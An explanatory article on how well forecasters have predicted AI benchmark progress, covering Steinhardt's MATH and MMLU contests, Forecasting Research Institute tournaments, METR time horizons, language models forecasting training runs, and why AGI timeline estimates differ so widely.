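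Hypermind limited how wide a distribution participants could enter, which explains part of the overconfidence. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have covered the MMLU result. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had paid another group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 for a forecast without this limit. Minerva's 2022 MATH score of 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

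The contest's long-range forecast was no more accurate. The median prediction for the top MATH score in June 2025 was 52%, with a range of roughly 40% to 60%. The record entered that range three years early and had reached 94.8% by the start of 2025, according to Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021). Metaculus users' median for that date was 95%, but this was their closing forecast, made when most of the answer was known.

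### How Steinhardt changed his method

Steinhardt had himself thought the contest's forecasts for MATH too high. In July 2022 he registered his own forecasts for the following June, after a one-hour session in which his research group looked at each test from several angles. For MATH, these were the main ones:

- The record had risen by about 2.9 points a month, which would bring it to 85% in a year. Progress on other tests had usually slowed after a first large gain, so he assumed 60% of that pace, which gives 71%.
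- The group listed known ways to improve on Minerva, such as more training on mathematical text and better selection among many attempted answers. Together they might add 21 points, which also gives 71%.
- There was a 12% chance that nobody would publish a significant improvement.

He then moved slightly towards the Metaculus forecast and settled on a median of 73%, with a 10% chance of a score below 55% and a 10% chance of one above 90%. His median for MMLU was 82%.

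Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that the outcomes, 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts. Metaculus users did about as well. Hypermind's participants did well on MATH but badly on MMLU, where the result was again far outside their forecast distribution. Their median forecast for MMLU in July had been 72.5%, although a model combining the strengths of two existing ones would already have scored about 74%.

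Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had identified most of the sources of improvement, but had forgotten that larger models are usually also trained on more text. He also had not considered that the next record-holder might be worse than Minerva in some respect. That model was trained on only 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, compared with Minerva's 26 billion.

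The rules on eligible results mattered more than any of these oversights. Steinhardt's median was off by 3.4 points, while a better way of selecting answers would have added about 10 points to the MATH record, but it relied on training data that the rules excluded. Soon after the deadline, GPT-4 scored 84.3% using a tool that runs code, which the rules also excluded because contestants in the original competitions have no calculators.

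### Wrong about the pace or too sure

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people. Some were experts in AI or other fields, and others were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting many kinds of events. Steinhardt compared their forecasts for the MATH benchmark in 2024 with one he had made at about the same time. The AI experts' median was 80%, close to his 80.7%, but their intervals were too narrow. They gave a 5% chance to a score above 95%, while he gave the same chance to a score above 97.5%. A year later, Metaculus users' forecasts implied a 15% chance of a score above 95% and a 7% chance of one above 97.5%.

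The superforecasters gave wider intervals than the experts, but their forecasts still looked worse. By the same measure, their 95% limit had a 25% chance of being exceeded on MATH and a 50% chance on MMLU. They underestimated the pace of progress. In the first round of the tournament, around the time of Minerva's release, they put their limit for MATH in 2024 at 55%, less than five points above Minerva's score.

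Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

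These four surprises are related, because someone who underestimates how fast language models in general are improving will forecast too low in all four cases. They are closer to one mistake counted four times. They don't reflect a general pessimism about technology, since the same forecasters expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more capture of carbon dioxide from the air by 2024 than the world achieved.

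Disagreement between experts is another reason to widen an interval. In a panel that the institute has surveyed since 2025, about half of the variation in forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and half from differences between experts (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). If both halves are variances, a range that covers the whole panel's uncertainty should be about 1.4 (√2) times as wide as a typical expert's range.

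### The panel's forecasts since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports predictions, made in late 2025, of the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

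The apparent error of almost five years is based on a set of only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 58%. A reader of the report noted that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem and together had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 solved only two more than those models combined.

In April and May 2026, the panel predicted METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The longest horizon at the time was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

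The experts had in effect predicted a doubling every seven months or so, because

log₂(3.4 / 1.5) ≈ 1.2 doublings in about 255 days.

That is slightly slower than METR's trend since 2019, which is the slowest trend METR reports. The forecast got the pace wrong, but by less than the 2021 forecasts for MATH did.

*2025 in AI predictions* (2025), by contrast, finds that most of the notable predictions it reviewed for that year overestimated progress. It adds that the sample is biased, because people who make bold near-term predictions tend to expect a lot from AI.

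### Milestones without a test

Before these contests, the best-known forecasts of language ability came from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys machine-learning researchers. Its milestones describe skills rather than scores. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the predicted years with the years in which AI reached the milestones. The predictions include three language skills, all expected in 2027:

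- transcribing speech in a variety of accents as well as a human
- reading a passage aloud so that listeners cannot tell the recording from a human's
- handling telephone banking as well as a human

Asterisk counted none of the three milestones as reached. The exact date of a milestone is hard to determine because a program might transcribe clear speech better than most people but do worse than most in a noisy room. Disagreement about the definition can shift the date by a year, which can easily be more than the forecast's error.

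Researchers in the same surveys expected AI to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals in 2037. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into such a journal that year. By mid-year she thought she had been wrong, but on a closer look she found the case more ambiguous (*Hurtling through 2026*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026). Even if AI has not quite reached this milestone, it seems to have come close about a decade earlier than the surveyed researchers expected.

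Professional forecasting sites write stricter questions, but their record is incomplete too. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of the 111 AI questions that Metaculus users began forecasting in 2019 had a clear answer by June 2023. Some of the others were not yet due.

### Trend lines against judgement

Since people so often underestimated progress, a forecaster might do better to ignore their opinions and extend the current trend. The 2022 tournament offers some support for this. Over its 38 resolved questions, individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

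Most of those questions had nothing to do with language models, however. Many concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly, which suit simple rules. Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023 give a more direct comparison, although for only two tests:

| Test | Past pace continued | Steinhardt's median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 85% | 73% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | 89% | 82% | 86.4% |

Extending a straight line through past scores predicted MMLU better than Steinhardt's judgement did, but it did much worse on MATH. MMLU had several earlier records, while almost all of the past progress on MATH came from Minerva's single jump. The line spread that jump over the months before it, though scores had not been rising steadily at that rate. Judgement helped on MATH because Steinhardt knew what usually happens after a first large gain.

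A larger group later did well on a different set of tests. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people, most of them with no more than five years' experience in AI, predicted the best scores at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their forecasts with the results, including these four:

| Test | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
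|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The average error is 10 points, whereas a forecast of no change would have missed by 30 to 40. That range depends on which starting scores are used, because OpenAI's o3 raised two of them while the survey was open. The 10-point error is similar to those in the backtests by Pimpale and colleagues. Their trend-based forecast for SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 was 87% with the best tools, almost the same as the survey's 88%, and both were too high.

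The median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 points too low. The trend in past scores was a good guide, but several participants didn't extend it and simply expected the test to be hard. Others thought that laboratories would avoid publishing high scores on such a test, which was plausible given companies' incentives.

For benchmarks with a steady record, the evidence favours starting from the trend and departing from it only for a specific reason. Forecasters who used the trend line have been about as accurate as the line alone. A new benchmark with one or two results has too little data to extrapolate from, so the history of similar benchmarks is a better guide.

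### Forecasting the rest of a training run

Language models can now make such forecasts. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 of them with curve-fitting programs and other methods on 682 real training runs. Each forecaster predicted the rest of a run from its first 20%. The language models also received the run's settings, a description and parts of its code, while the curve fitters received only the numbers.

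The study's skill score is 0 for a forecast that repeats the last observed value and 1 for a perfect forecast. A score of 0.66 therefore means that the forecast's error, as a geometric average over runs, is about a third of the error from repeating the last value.

| Type of run | Best language model | Best curve fitter |
|---|---|---|
| Falling prediction error | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Rewards in reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |

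A program given only the numbers forecasts smooth error curves almost as well as the best language model. Rewards in reinforcement learning are much noisier, and information about the experiment helps to forecast them. About a third of the best language model's advantage on these runs came from reading the experiment's description and code.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a set of models in which a change in the code took effect only after the first 20% of training, so it was impossible to tell from the early curves which of two runs would finish ahead. Given a description of the change, two of the language models ranked all 36 pairs correctly, while picking the run that was ahead early on was right only 46% of the time.

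The forecasting task behind this result is quite different from predicting a benchmark record several years ahead. Someone forecasting a single run knows the network, the training text and the planned length, because the developers have already fixed them. A benchmark record depends on runs that nobody has designed yet. In the experiment with the code change, for example, the language models succeeded after someone had told them what would change, whereas nobody could have described Minerva to the participants in Steinhardt's first contest.

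Even within a single run, forecasting skill fell when public logs were sparse, to 0.31 for Claude Opus 5, and no method could reliably predict which runs would fail. Forecasting an AI agent's later progress on a research task from a single attempt was no better than repeating its last score. The study therefore supports curve fitting over short stretches of a smooth process under a fixed plan. A training run matches that description much better than a decade of AI research does.

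### Dates for general AI

Forecasters who have seen the same benchmark scores give dates for general AI that are decades apart. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, relies on benchmark pace the most. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

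The group's original model extends the trend in METR's time horizon to a length at which an AI should be good enough to count as an Automated Coder. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), that length determines how much effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) an Automated Coder requires. The model then estimates when AI developers will have that much. Discussing an earlier edition, one of the model's creators gave 5.5 months as his median for the time horizon's current doubling time, which is slower than the recent trend. He also put his own date later than the model's because suitable training data might run short. In the mid-2026 edition, the group moved its dates slightly earlier.

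Earlier forecasters used computing power in a similar way. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts that Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that general AI would arrive in 2010, and revised this to 2040 in 1999. Cotra estimated in 2020 how much compute it would take to train a network comparable to a brain, and arrived at a median of 2050. These forecasters had to guess how much computing power general AI would require. The AI Futures Project can start from a measurement on METR's scale, but it still has to judge what task length an Automated Coder needs to reach.

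Metaculus has two questions about when an AI system will meet a list of conditions. For "weakly general AI", one system must pass a Turing test, answer questions about what pronouns refer to, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The "first general AI system" must pass a two-hour Turing test against expert judges, average 90% on MMLU, solve programming problems and assemble a model car. In July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for the first question and October 2032 for the second. The pace of benchmark progress directly affects when the conditions will be met, because some of them are benchmark scores.

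The Forecasting Research Institute's panel uses the most demanding definition. The AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panelists estimate when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. The median estimate is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

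Those dates apply only if the milestone arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gives an 80% chance. The experts' conditional dates are 2039 for a 25% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2065 for 75%. Without the condition, the chance by 2050 is

0.8 × 50% = 40%,

and by 2065 it is 60%. The year with an even chance is therefore somewhere between, probably in the late 2050s. (Multiplying two medians gives only an approximation, because they may come from different people.)

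The panel uses no formula, so each member decides how much weight to give benchmarks. Asking about the panel's future opinion can also cause confusion. For an earlier question, panelists predicted what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios for 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) criticises the institute for presenting such shares as probabilities. Every member could expect 30% of the panel to choose the fastest scenario and still be sure that it will not win a majority.

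### Why the dates are so far apart

The two Metaculus medians show how much definitions matter. They come from the same site at the same time but are four years apart, mainly because the later one has more demanding conditions, including assembling a model car. The Automated Coder concerns one occupation in one company, while the panel's AI must cover every office job at an expert level and at a reasonable price. An Automated Coder could therefore arrive decades before the panel's AI without making either forecast wrong.

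Expected slowdowns account for a smaller part. The median expert on the panel expects models to manage eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2030. METR put the time horizon at that reliability at 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026. If it grows as fast as the horizon for 50% reliability, it will reach eight hours around January 2027 on the trend since 2019, or in November 2026 on the trend since 2023. The experts therefore add about three years for slower progress.

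The experts' two forecasts for this horizon together imply a sharp slowdown. They expected the horizon to reach 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, with a doubling time of seven months until then. Reaching eight hours only in 2030 would take another 1.2 doublings, at more than two years each. Probably few of the experts checked one answer against the other. Mythos almost reached their December figure in May, so the slowdown had at least not begun when they expected it.

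Their date for eight-hour tasks is about 20 years before their conditional date for general AI. That gap covers the demanding definition of general AI, any slowdown on much longer tasks, and the step from benchmark scores to paid work. No published forecast separates these factors, but disagreements between individuals suggest that the step to paid work is important. Epoch AI compares Lifland, whose median for general AI was around 2031, with Ege Erdil of Mechanize, who expects it to take several decades. A crucial difference between them is how much they think people can learn from benchmark scores about progress towards general AI. In the survey about 2025, people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate on benchmarks as people who expected this later.

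Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) considers it unlikely that models will complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. Even if they could, it doubts that full automation of AI research would follow in time. It treats METR's results as some reason to expect full automation by 2033, but its overall estimate gives more weight to the absence of unusually fast progress in 2025.

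Other forecasters revised their expectations in the opposite direction. Over the nine months to spring 2026, the panel's experts raised their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means an impact comparable to that of electricity. The superforecasters, who had underestimated benchmark progress the most in the 2022 tournament, raised theirs by about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

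Practical use does not always lag behind benchmark scores. The 421 people in the 2025 survey made benchmark forecasts that were mostly close, but they underestimated revenue. They predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together have annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, and the figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. But revenue grew almost fivefold from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion, while many participants expected threefold growth at most, which would have given only $19.2 billion.
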